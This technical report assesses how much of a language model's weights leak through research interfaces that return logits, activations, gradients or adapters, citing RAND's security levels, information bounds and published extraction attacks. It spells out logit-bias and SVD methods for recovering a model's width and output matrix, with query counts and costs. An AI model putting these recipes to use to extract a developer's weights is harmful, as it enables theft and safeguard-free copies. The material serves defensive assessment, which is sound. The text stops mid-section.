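# How much of a model's weights leaks when a research interface returns logits, activations, gradients or fine-tuned adapters

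## What a research interface returns and what counts as leaked weights

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture, the fixed sequence of operations that uses them, can run the model. A research interface is a service that lets outsiders query or modify a model while its weights stay on the developer's machines. Ordinary commercial interfaces return text, but a research interface may also return raw scores for every possible next word, intermediate values from inside the network, the rates at which outputs change with inputs or weights, or the products of further training. The developer's computers calculate all of these from the weights, so each answer carries some information about them, and enough answers may let a caller work out the weights.

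Developers keep weights private because a release cannot be undone and because anyone with a copy avoids nearly all of the model's cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) to run such a model. Weights have leaked even when a developer shared them only with vetted people. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

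Researchers who want to know how a network arrives at its answers cannot do much with text alone, so many study an open model as a stand-in for the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested that substitution on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which parts of the input had produced it, though the gap narrowed, and sometimes reversed, once the comparison took the correct answer into account. Outside safety evaluators also want access to internals, and signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to provide it where appropriate.

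In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager propose, as a compromise, an interface that gives each researcher the minimum access the work needs. How much that access reveals about the weights is a separate question. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane asked how deeply a developer could let people analyze a model without helping someone recreate it, and whether studying single neurons would already go too far. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed how different forms of access affect model theft as an open research question.

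### From a token to the logits

Take Llama 3.1 70B, whose architecture Meta has published, as the reference model. It has about 70.6 billion weights. Text enters as tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Each token's number selects one row of the embedding matrix, a vector of 8,192 numbers, and this vector starts the token's residual stream: the running vector that each of the model's 80 layers reads and adds to. Writing x for that vector and N for normalisation, a layer computes

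x ← x + Attention(N(x)), and then x ← x + FeedForward(N(x)).

Normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. This keeps the numbers at a steady scale from layer to layer.

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Three matrices turn the normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the comparisons into proportions that sum to one (the attention pattern), and averages the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix maps the result back to 8,192 numbers. The layer does this in 64 parallel heads.

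The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Two matrices each expand the token's 8,192 numbers to 28,672. The block applies a fixed nonlinear function to one of the two results, then multiplies it by the other entry by entry. Each of the product's 28,672 entries is a neuron. A third matrix reduces the product back to 8,192 numbers. These blocks hold about 80% of the model's weights, so a leak that reveals none of those weights leaves most of the model unknown.

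After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by the output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The results are the logits z, one raw score for each possible next token. The log-probability of token i is

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Log-probabilities are the logits minus a term that is the same for every token, so they keep all the differences between logits and lose only their common offset. The server generates the text the user sees by randomly drawing one token at a time according to these probabilities.

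A hidden activation is any vector of intermediate values along this path, and a hook point is a place where the interface lets the caller read or overwrite one. A second pass computes the gradients. It starts from a loss, a single number calculated from the output, and works back through the layers to find how fast the loss changes with each activation or weight. Fine-tuning uses gradients to continue training. In the popular LoRA method, the original matrix W stays fixed and training adjusts only an added product BA of two thin matrices. This pair is the adapter, which the developer may keep on its servers or hand over. Alternatively, the user receives an emulator, a compressed stand-in for part of the model, and uses it to fine-tune away from the developer's servers.

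| Return value | Where it arises | Amount on Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled token | Draw from the output probabilities | One choice among 128,256 |
| Logits or log-probabilities | Output layer | 128,256 numbers per token |
| Residual stream | Between any two layers | 8,192 numbers per token |
| Neuron activations | Inside one feed-forward block | 28,672 numbers per token |
| Gradient for an activation | Backward pass, at the residual stream | 8,192 numbers per token |
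| Gradient for weights | Backward pass, at one feed-forward matrix | 234,881,024 numbers per loss |
| LoRA adapter with inner width 16 | Fine-tuning of one 8,192 × 8,192 matrix | 262,144 numbers per adapter |

Most of these return values are already available for open models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a shared service, the US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), that runs large models for researchers who lack the hardware. The researcher writes experiment code, and the NNsight software turns it into a graph of reads and writes attached to the model's computation. The server runs this graph with the model and returns the values the researcher marked for saving. One short example overwrites three neurons in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B during the prompt "The truth is the", and the model completes the sentence with the opposite of its usual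 answer. The service also computes gradients and supports training loops. Because the models are open, their parameters don't need protecting. Users can work with a copy of them, and NDIF lists parameters among the things NNsight exposes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to serve closed models this way. A company that did so would have to remove access to the parameters and then consider what the remaining values reveal about them.

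### Imitations, equivalent copies and the stored numbers

The word "extraction" covers very different losses. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide for practitioners, uses it to mean training a copycat on a model's answers. This is distillation, the method behind several alleged copying campaigns against commercial models. It does not recover the model's weights, whereas parameter recovery means computing the weights themselves.

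*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence, which an assessor needs to tell apart. Accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer on inputs from the task. Fidelity is the probability that the copy agrees with the original on inputs from some chosen distribution, and in the paper's experiments agreement meant the same top label. If the original mistakes an ankle boot for a trainer, a copy that makes the same mistake gains fidelity but loses accuracy. A functionally equivalent copy matches the original's output on every possible input, so it has perfect fidelity on any distribution.

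A model trained to imitate another tends not to become equivalent to it. The same researchers repeatedly trained small classifiers of clothing images on identical data labelled by the original model, changing only the random elements of training. The resulting models agreed on about 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the original and 60.2% of random inputs. Fixing the random seeds raised the first figure only to 93.7%, because arithmetic on graphics processors also varies between runs. These percentages come from a ten-class problem on which the models were about 90% accurate, and they should not be applied to language models. The general pattern, in which models agree well near the training data and diverge away from it, is more likely to carry over.

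At the other extreme, recovering the exact stored numbers from outputs is impossible for many networks, because different weights can compute the same function. A change to the weights that leaves every output unchanged is a symmetry. Consider a network with one input x and two neurons, where ReLU(a) is a when a is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) + 5·ReLU(x − 1).

At x = 2 the output is 3·4 + 5·1 = 17. Now double the first neuron's incoming weight and halve its outgoing one:

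g(x) = 1.5·ReLU(4x) + 5·ReLU(x − 1).

At x = 2 this gives 1.5·8 + 5·1 = 17 again. The two functions agree for every x because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, and the same holds for any positive factor. Swapping the order of the two neurons, or adding a third that never switches on, also leaves the function unchanged.

Transformers have their own symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the logits identical up to rounding error. In a Llama feed-forward block, one can multiply a neuron's weights in the up projection, whose output skips the nonlinear function, by a nonzero constant and divide its weights in the down projection by the same constant. One can also rotate the entire residual stream after folding each normalisation's gains into the next matrix. The rotation doesn't change the root mean square used in normalisation, and the matrices that take the stream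 as input can undo it.

These symmetries don't protect the developer, because a thief who recovers g instead of f has a network that works just as well. The symmetries also depend on what the interface returns. In the example, the first neuron's value at x = 2 is 4 in one network and 8 in the other, so a caller who can read that neuron through a single hook point can distinguish two sets of weights that produce identical outputs.

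However, strict equivalence is a poor threshold for an assessor. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, which means no known method does it efficiently in the worst case, even with both sets of weights. They also construct networks whose recovery needs a number of queries exponential in their width. A more usable threshold is read access in effect, which a caller has if they can, within the query budget, rebuild weights that run nearly like the original, using far fewer resources than training or distillation would. A query budget is a cap on the queries, tokens or returned numbers available to a caller or a group of callers. Partial leaks fall below this threshold. For instance, the reference model's output matrix has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total, and knowing all of them would not let anyone run the model.

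### Questions to ask of any interface

Six facts about an interface largely decide which recovery methods could apply to it.

- What does it return, and from where? A value read right beside a weight matrix constrains that matrix directly. A value read many layers later mixes the effects of everything in between.
- At what precision? Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of networks with one hidden layer from their outputs, but they assumed 64-bit logits. Language models commonly compute in 16 bits or fewer, and a method that depends on tiny differences may not survive the rounding.
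- Does the caller send tokens or arbitrary vectors? The same attack moves along a straight line through the input space and looks for the bends where one neuron switches on. A caller who can send only tokens has 128,256 fixed points to choose from at each position and no line to move along.
- Can the caller write as well as read? Someone who sets the input of a layer and reads its output can study that layer in isolation, whatever the earlier layers do.
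- How many queries can callers make, counted across everyone who might be working together? A limit per account means little if one person can open fifty accounts.
- What does the caller already know? RAND considers architecture harder to protect than weights, since it is a small amount of information that many employees need, so the prudent assumption is that the caller has it. A developer who fine-tuned a public model has a worse problem, because the caller starts with a close approximation to most of the weights.

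### How RAND's security levels treat interfaces

RAND sets out five security levels for weights, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Rules for interfaces begin at SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. At this level, even authorised users cannot directly read any copy of the weights, and each interface has to follow an approved design.

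One design allows only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For the public, these could take text and return tokens or logits. For trusted researchers, RAND suggests one function that takes embedding vectors and returns the final layer's results, and another that takes gradients at the final layer and returns gradients at the input. Judged by the six questions, this pair gives researchers a lot of access, because they can send in arbitrary vectors and get back both activations and gradients. Security therefore depends heavily on the certification, which RAND warns can easily fail. A function that looks up one weight by its index leaks the whole model if called repeatedly. So does one that runs the model with any loss function the caller supplies and returns the loss, presumably because the "loss" could simply be a weight.

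The second design lets users run any code next to the weights but caps the total output, for example at less than 1% of the weights' size per year. RAND's sample limit of 400 KB an hour comes to about 3.5 GB a year, well under 1% of a one-terabyte model. In its other, much looser example, fifty researchers with a quota of 1 GB a month each could together take out 600 GB in a year. RAND also advises treating the effective size of the weights as at least ten times smaller than their size in memory, because compressed or partial copies may still be useful. For a one-terabyte model, that is at most 100 GB, which the fifty researchers could take out in two months. The design therefore has to rely on the cap on total output rather than on personal quotas.

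The third design gives engineers unrestricted access inside an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND notes that much existing debugging and interpretability software fits none of the three designs because it provides full access to the weights.

At SL4, output limits apply to every connection and are enforced in hardware, and RAND suggests adding a small amount of noise to log-probabilities. For SL5, RAND describes dedicated hardware that could run and fine-tune a model but never output its weights, and that would restrict the loss functions it accepts. In 2024, RAND knew of no implementation of this hardware. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and placed little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and impossible to apply without seriously harming legitimate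 work.

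## Setting an upper bound from the size of the answers

The caps on total output that RAND recommends rest on arithmetic that an assessor can do for any interface before studying a single attack. An answer of b bits can take at most 2^b different values, so after N answers a caller holds one of at most 2^(bN) possible records. Each record can lead to only one guess at the weights. If the weights could equally well have any of 2^S settings, a caller who wants to be sure of guessing right needs at least as many possible records as settings, which means

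N ≥ S / b.

A caller can't get around this limit by choosing questions cleverly, because each new question can depend only on answers already in the record. Guessing helps very little, because a caller whose answers fall k bits short of S has at most a 1 in 2^k chance of guessing right. With a shortfall of 20 bits, that chance is at most about one in a million.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a more general bound that replaces the size of the answer with I, the average number of bits the answer carries about the secret. For K equally likely secrets and a tolerated error rate ε, the caller needs at least [(1 − ε) log₂K − 1] / I queries. They applied their theory to hidden instructions, safety filters and deleted text rather than to weights, but the same formula applies to any secret. The value of I never exceeds b and can be much smaller. When a server draws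 a token at random, for instance, part of what the caller sees reflects the draw and not the weights.

### Floors for the reference model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) confirms the layer count, widths and number of attention heads given earlier for the reference model. Groups of eight heads share their keys and values, so the key and value matrices are only 1,024 wide. The paper rounds the vocabulary to 128,000. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has the exact figure of 128,256 for a version of Llama 3 70B with the same dimensions, and it lists the embedding and output matrices as separate. The weights then add up as follows:

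- attention, per layer: 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 + 2 × 8,192 × 1,024 = 150,994,944
- feed-forward block, per layer: 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 = 704,643,072
- normalisation gains, per layer: 2 × 8,192 = 16,384
- embedding and output matrices together: 2 × 128,256 × 8,192 = 2,101,346,304

With 80 layers and the 8,192 gains of the final normalisation, the total is 70,553,706,496 weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 141 GB, or 1.13 trillion bits. Symmetries hardly reduce the number of weights. The largest described earlier, the freedom to rotate the residual stream, removes about 34 million, or 0.05% of the total.

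If the interface returns only text, each generated token carries at most log₂(128,256) bits, or about 17 bits. Recovering all the weights therefore takes at least 66 billion generated tokens. Tokens in the caller's prompt don't count, since the caller already knows them.

The model computes all 128,256 logits for a token from one vector of 8,192 numbers and an output matrix that never changes. Once the caller knows that matrix, each new set of logits adds at most 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, which puts the floor at about 8.6 million tokens. The logits also reveal the output matrix itself, which lowers the floor to about 8.5 million. Counting every logit separately, at 16 bits each, would give about 2 million bits per token and a floor of only 550,000 tokens.

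An interface that returns the residual stream after every layer sends 80 × 8,192 numbers, or 1.31 MB, for each token. The floor, where the answers contain as many bits as the weights, is then about 108,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a single very long prompt could exceed it.

### Why passing the floor does not recover the weights

The floor assumes that every returned bit is new information about the weights, and it ignores the work of computing the weights from the answers. Jagielski and colleagues construct hard-to-extract networks for which the first assumption fails. Each network has a hidden layer of 3k neurons and can return zero on all but a fraction 1/p^k of its inputs, where p is the number of values each input can take. With k = 10 and p = 256, as for 8-bit pixels, such a network can have ten inputs, 30 neurons and 361 weights, including biases.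 If each answer has as many bits as a weight, the floor is 361 queries. But a caller learns almost nothing from repeated zeros, and finding the inputs that return something else takes about 256^10 queries, or 10^24, in the worst case.

Nobody trains a language model to behave like that, so the example proves that the gap can be enormous but not that it usually is. Computation is a more common obstacle, because most outputs depend on weights from many layers multiplied together and passed through nonlinear functions. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that numerical outputs add constraints but don't reduce recovering a deep network to ordinary linear regression. Even if the answers determine a single set of weights, there may be no feasible way to find it.

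If the cap on total output is below the floor, no attack, including one not yet invented, can recover all the weights. A cap above the floor doesn't show that recovery is possible, so the assessor has to look at the known recovery methods for each return value. Some of the weights could still leak under a cap below the floor. For example, 8,192 complete sets of logits are large enough to hold the whole output matrix.

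### How many bits a thief needs

In their work on classifiers, Biswas and colleagues note that a label chosen from K classes carries at most log₂K bits, but caution that this limit on one response is not a lower bound on parameter recovery. Deriving such a bound also requires S, the amount the caller still has to learn, which is smaller than the file size suggests.

Weights stored in 16 bits hold less than 16 bits of information. The usual format spends one bit on the sign, eight on the exponent (the number's rough size) and seven on its digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, and some of those far more than others, so the exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information. *ZipServ* (2026) reports 2.57 to 2.74 bits across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Each weight therefore holds about 10.6 bits, and the reference model can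 be compressed from 141 GB to about 94 GB without changing any weights. The smaller size is the right one to use when calculating the minimum leakage needed for exact recovery. For a fine-tuned version of a public model, S is even smaller.

A thief may also accept a degraded copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies an intruder who already has the weights on a compromised server and has to smuggle them out over the network. The intruder can compress the weights much more than ordinary compression does, because the model doesn't have to run efficiently straight away and more training can repair the damage later.

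Their method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a short codebook. It then compresses the remaining error the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the thief expands the codes back into full weights and trains the model on ordinary text. Brown and colleagues tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

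| Model and retraining | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 56.5 |
| Retrained on 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| Retrained on 1 billion tokens | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| Retrained on 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 70.5 |
| Retrained on 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| Retrained on 50 million tokens | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| Retrained on 50 million tokens | 1.5 | 48.5 |

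The 1.15-bit copy is about 14 times smaller than the original, though Brown and colleagues describe it as 16 times smaller with no loss of downstream performance. The exam score understates the damage. The copy's loss on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it typically gave the correct next token only about two-thirds of the probability the original did. The repair took only a billion tokens of retraining, about 0.01% of Qwen2's training data. The same retraining applied to random weights left the exam score at chance, so the copy's ability came from the stolen bits. The larger model did worse, but it also got a twentieth as much retraining, so the two results don't show how compressibility changes with size.

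The paper's most striking ratio is 160 to 1, for Llama 3 70B at 0.1 bits per weight. At that ratio, the reference model would fit in less than 1 GB. However, the only evidence for it is the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. Brown and colleagues did not run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models, so the ratio isn't yet a sound basis for a budget. The 14-fold result has much better support and is consistent with RAND's tenfold allowance for compression.

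Applied to the reference model, these sizes give the following floors, in tokens for which the interface returns a value:

| Returned for each token | 16 bits per weight | 10.6 bits (no loss) | 1.15 bits (damaged copy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled token | 66 billion | 44 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Logits | 8.6 million | 5.7 million | 620,000 |
| Residual stream after every layer | 108,000 | 71,000 | 7,700 |

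The last column is a planning figure, not a proven minimum. It assumes that a 70-billion-weight model compresses as well as one with 1.5 billion. A successful compression also shows only that 1.15 bits per weight can be enough, and fewer might be too. A caller outside the server has a harder job than Brown and colleagues' intruder, who can compress the weights before sending anything, because the caller has to work with whatever the interface returns.

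Compression can make stealing a model's weights practical. Brown and colleagues model a theft from a system with 1.8 trillion weights that returns only text. At the top of their ranges, the intruder controls 200,000 accounts, each receiving 240,000 bits a day, and hides stolen data in a tenth of the output. Their formula gives 6,000 days for the uncompressed weights and 188 days at 32-fold compression. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, this raises the odds of finishing unnoticed from about 0.2% to 83%. Developers can't do much to prevent the compression. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to make its weights less compressible, the resources the intruder needed rose by only 3% to 10%.

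### Text alone already permits imitation

An interface that returns only text still exposes the model to distillation, so the leakage from a research interface should be compared with what text already gives away. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax.

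The campaigns then grew. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two US senators in June that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic also attributed 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot and 12.1 million over 14 days in July to DeepSeek.

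Alibaba's requests made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, giving the company worked examples to train on. If those 151 million exchanges averaged 440 generated tokens, the campaign collected more text than the 66-billion-token minimum for a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Anthropic says the campaign improved Alibaba's Qwen models and does not say it recovered a copy of Claude.

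In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation significantly improved coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject. The distilled model lacked the original's safeguards. A developer mainly worried about such abilities spreading therefore already faces much of that risk from offering an ordinary text service.

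However, an imitator has to supply its own model and the computing power to train it, and doesn't get the original network. Even close agreement between the two reveals little about the original's weights. Using a method with privileged access to the originals' internals, Biswas and colleagues rebuilt small classifiers that matched the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 fresh inputs. When they ran the step that works out the signs of the recovered weights without access to the true weights, it got more signs wrong, but the finished networks still agreed closely with the originals.

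A research programme may also attract people who only want the model's text outputs. Anthropic lists security research programmes, educational accounts and startups among the routes that distillers most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

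## Assessing logits and log-probabilities

Of the values a research interface might return, logits have the best-documented leak. In early 2024, two teams independently found that a caller who collects enough logits can compute a model's output matrix. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked OpenAI's commercial models with the company's permission. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness and argued that the weakness does more good than harm.

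### From logits to the output matrix

The output layer computes the logits as z = Wg, where g is the final hidden vector, with h entries, and W is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token and h columns. In the reference model, h is 8,192. For every prompt, the logits are a weighted sum of the same h columns of W.

Suppose a caller sends more than h prompts, where h is the model's width, and makes the returned logit vectors the columns of a matrix Z. Then Z = WH, where W is the model's output weight matrix and the columns of H are the hidden vectors for those prompts. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. A product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, and H has only h rows, so the rank of Z is at most h. In practice it is almost always exactly h, so the caller can find the model's width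 by computing the rank of Z.

Real answers contain rounding errors, which hide the exact rank. The caller gets around this with the singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation Z = UΣVᵀ that splits a matrix into perpendicular patterns and gives each a strength, called its singular value. There are h large singular values, followed by a sharp drop to tiny ones that come only from rounding. The same factorisation also gives the weights. Since WH = UΣVᵀ, multiplying both sides by V gives

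UΣ = W(HV) = WG.

The caller can compute the left side. The right side is the true output matrix multiplied by an unknown h by h matrix G.

For example, suppose a model has three tokens and a width of one, and W is the column (1, 2, −3). A prompt with hidden value 2 gives the logits (2, 4, −6), and a prompt with hidden value −1 gives (−1, −2, 3). The second set of logits is −½ times the first, so the matrix with these two columns has rank one. Its singular values are about 8.37 and 0, and the nonzero column of UΣ is (2.24, 4.47, −6.71), which is W multiplied by 2.24. The caller can't find that factor from the logits, because a model with a W 2.24 times larger and hidden values 2.24 times smaller gives the same logits.

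Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits. For the first prompt they are (−2.13, −0.13, −10.13), and their average is −4.13. Subtracting the average from each gives back (2, 4, −6). In general, this recovers the logits minus their own average, which is enough for the attack.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models, including LLaMA 65B, which is as wide as the reference model. Their width estimates were off by at most one for five of the models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but used only 757 directions at its default precision. To check the recovered matrices, the researchers used the true weights to find the best G and measured the remaining error, which was at least 100 times smaller than the error of a random matrix. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or 4 bits made no meaningful difference to how easily they found its width.

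### What the reference model would lose

An interface that returns full logits for the reference model would leak this layer after slightly more than 8,192 answers. If it returns logits at every position of a prompt, one prompt of slightly more than 8,192 tokens is enough. The answers take up about 2.1 GB at 16 bits per logit, so collecting them would take about seven months under RAND's sample limit of 400 KB an hour. A caller who wants only the width needs the logits of slightly more than 8,192 vocabulary tokens in each answer, or about 134 MB.

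The layer has 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the model. The attack determines 984 million numbers, and the other 67 million remain undetermined because of G. This leak gives an attacker far less than read access to the model would. The reference model has separate output and embedding matrices, but a model that uses the same matrix for both would expose both at once.

The caller can also use the recovered layer to solve for the final hidden activation from any later set of logits, up to the same unknown G. An assessor should therefore treat permission to read full logits as also granting access to that activation in scrambled coordinates.

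A caller who knows the final hidden vectors can't use the same attack on the layer before. The attack on W works because W maps 8,192 numbers to 128,256 logits, so the logits lie in a subspace of at most 8,192 dimensions. The last feed-forward block instead compresses 28,672 neuron values into 8,192 numbers. Its outputs can fill the whole space, so there is no drop in rank to detect. The residual stream then adds those outputs to everything the earlier layers wrote, and the neuron values themselves come from a nonlinear function of inputs the caller hasn't seen. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past the nonlinearity. Earlier attacks that recover several layers apply to small ReLU networks that accept arbitrary numbers as input and return precise outputs, and no commercial language model fits that description.

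An attacker might also be able to recover the unknown G if the developer stores W in 4 or 8 bits. Each weight must then be one of a few permitted values, and probably only one choice of G gives every entry of the matrix a permitted value. Carlini and colleagues point out that finding this G is NP-hard in general, though particular cases might be easier. Finding it would still reveal only that one layer.

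### Rebuilding logits from restricted answers

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned full logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let callers add a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100, to the logits of up to 300 tokens before the server computed the probabilities. Developers use this bias to ban words or steer the text, but an attacker can use it to push any token into the top five.

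The simplest method keeps one token R as a reference, usually the most likely one, and adds the same large bias B to four others. Write y for a returned log-probability. The normalising term is the same for every token in an answer, so it cancels when the caller subtracts:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

If a token with a bias of 20 is returned at 14 above the reference, its true logit is 6 below the reference. Each query gives four new logits, so the caller works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time. One request can also cover several positions. The caller gives one token the largest bias, so the model keeps repeating it, and gives four others a smaller bias that keeps them in the top five. Each repetition lengthens the prompt, which produces a new hidden vector to measure.

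A more elaborate version treats the five log-probabilities as five linear equations and solves for five logits at once. It should need fewer queries, but it subtracts nearly equal numbers and was slower and less precise in tests.

Suppose instead that the interface returns one log-probability, for the top token, and allows only a bias of 0 or −1. Lowering another token t by 1 shrinks the normalising sum a little, and the top token's log-probability rises from y to y′. The size of the rise gives t's probability:

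p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1).

The rise is about 0.0063 for a token with a probability of 1%, but only about 0.0000006 for a token with a probability of one in a million, which rounding can easily hide.

The attack works even without log-probabilities, as long as the caller can set a bias and make the server always choose the top token. The caller looks for the smallest bias that makes a given token win. If the token's logit is 6 below the leader's, biases of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 all succeed and 3.125 fails, and repeatedly halving the remaining range converges on 6. A faster version biases many tokens in the same query. The winning token's biased logit must be at least as large as every other one, so a single answer gives hundreds of inequalities. The best version sets the biases so that each token has a similar chance of winning, which makes each answer as informative as possible.

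Carlini and colleagues measured how many bits of each recovered logit matched the true value, and how many queries each logit took. The last column uses their rates to estimate the total queries for all the logits needed to recover the reference model's output matrix.

| Interface returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries for the reference model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
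| Top five log-probabilities | Four tokens against a reference | 23.0 | 0.25 | 263 million |
| Top five log-probabilities | Five equations at once | 11.5 | 0.64 | 672 million |
| Top log-probability | Bias of −1 on one token | 6.1 | 1.0 | 1.05 billion |
| Top token only | Halving, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.5 billion |
| Top token only | Many tokens, biases at the middle of each range | 15.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 billion |
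| Top token only | Many tokens, equal chances of winning | 18.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 billion |

The counting argument from the previous section also applies here. When the caller can bias 300 tokens, each answer carries about log₂(300), or 8.2 bits, so recovering a logit to 18 bits of precision over a range of 100 takes at least 3.0 queries. The best method needs 3.7, so a better one could save little. The minimum assumes that logits are spread evenly over the range, and an attacker who knows their typical distribution could need somewhat fewer queries.

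Removing log-probabilities therefore makes the attack take about 15 times as many queries but doesn't stop it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo with the reference-token method would cost $512. At the same price per call, recovering the reference model's output matrix would cost about $1,300 with five log-probabilities and $19,000 with none.

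### The attacks on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues ran the four-token method on five models that OpenAI offered on 1 January 2024, the only production models they had advance permission to test. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole output matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
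| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the full matrix only from ada and babbage. After alignment with the true weights, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For the other three models, they extracted only the width, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI asked them not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths, and the researchers deleted the data from the attack.

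The ada and babbage answers also revealed which kind of normalisation the models use. LayerNorm subtracts the average from each hidden vector, which removes one dimension. RMSNorm, which the reference model uses, does not. After the caller subtracts the average answer, the answers from a LayerNorm model have one fewer large singular value than the model's width.

Finlayson and colleagues made their own estimate of the width of a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities. OpenAI's servers gave slightly different answers to identical requests, so they treated each answer as coming from one of a few copies of the model, and identified the copy by the gap between its two most likely unbiased tokens. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Because designers usually choose a power of two, the researchers guessed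 a true width of 4,096 and attributed the excess to corrupted answers, which can only raise the apparent rank. They added that most known models of that width have around 7 billion weights. Both inferences rest on convention rather than measurement, and outsiders can't check them because OpenAI keeps its figures private.

### The case for tolerating the leak

Finlayson and colleagues consider the leak useful enough to keep. The set of all logits a model can produce, which they call its image, differs between models and even between neighbouring checkpoints of the same training run. One full logit vector is enough to test whether a given model produced it, so users could detect unannounced changes to a model. If the logits change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only earlier layers. A different image means that the output matrix itself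 has changed, and a small, structured difference might indicate a LoRA update. An auditor could also catch a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence, although slight fine-tuning would defeat that test.

However, the researchers argue that the width alone doesn't help a competitor fully recover the output matrix or improve its own model. Once a caller knows the matrix's image, the first h logits of any new answer determine the rest, so a full answer from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would take about 800 calls instead of 25,000. That helps anyone who wants to distil the model or reconstruct hidden prompts, but the researchers point out that both threats already existed.

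The conclusion that the leak does little harm holds for a research interface as far as the weights are concerned, because the caller gains only one layer and a clue to the model's size. The benefit depends on who the callers are. They can use the model's image, the space its logits span, to check which version answered them, whereas if the interface returned a version number with every answer, they would have to trust the developer to report it honestly.

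### The ellipse left by the final normalisation

The logits also lie on an ellipse with as many dimensions as the model's width. The final normalisation gives every hidden vector the same length, apart from a tiny correction that prevents division by zero, so the vectors lie on a sphere. The gains and W then stretch and rotate that sphere into the ellipse.

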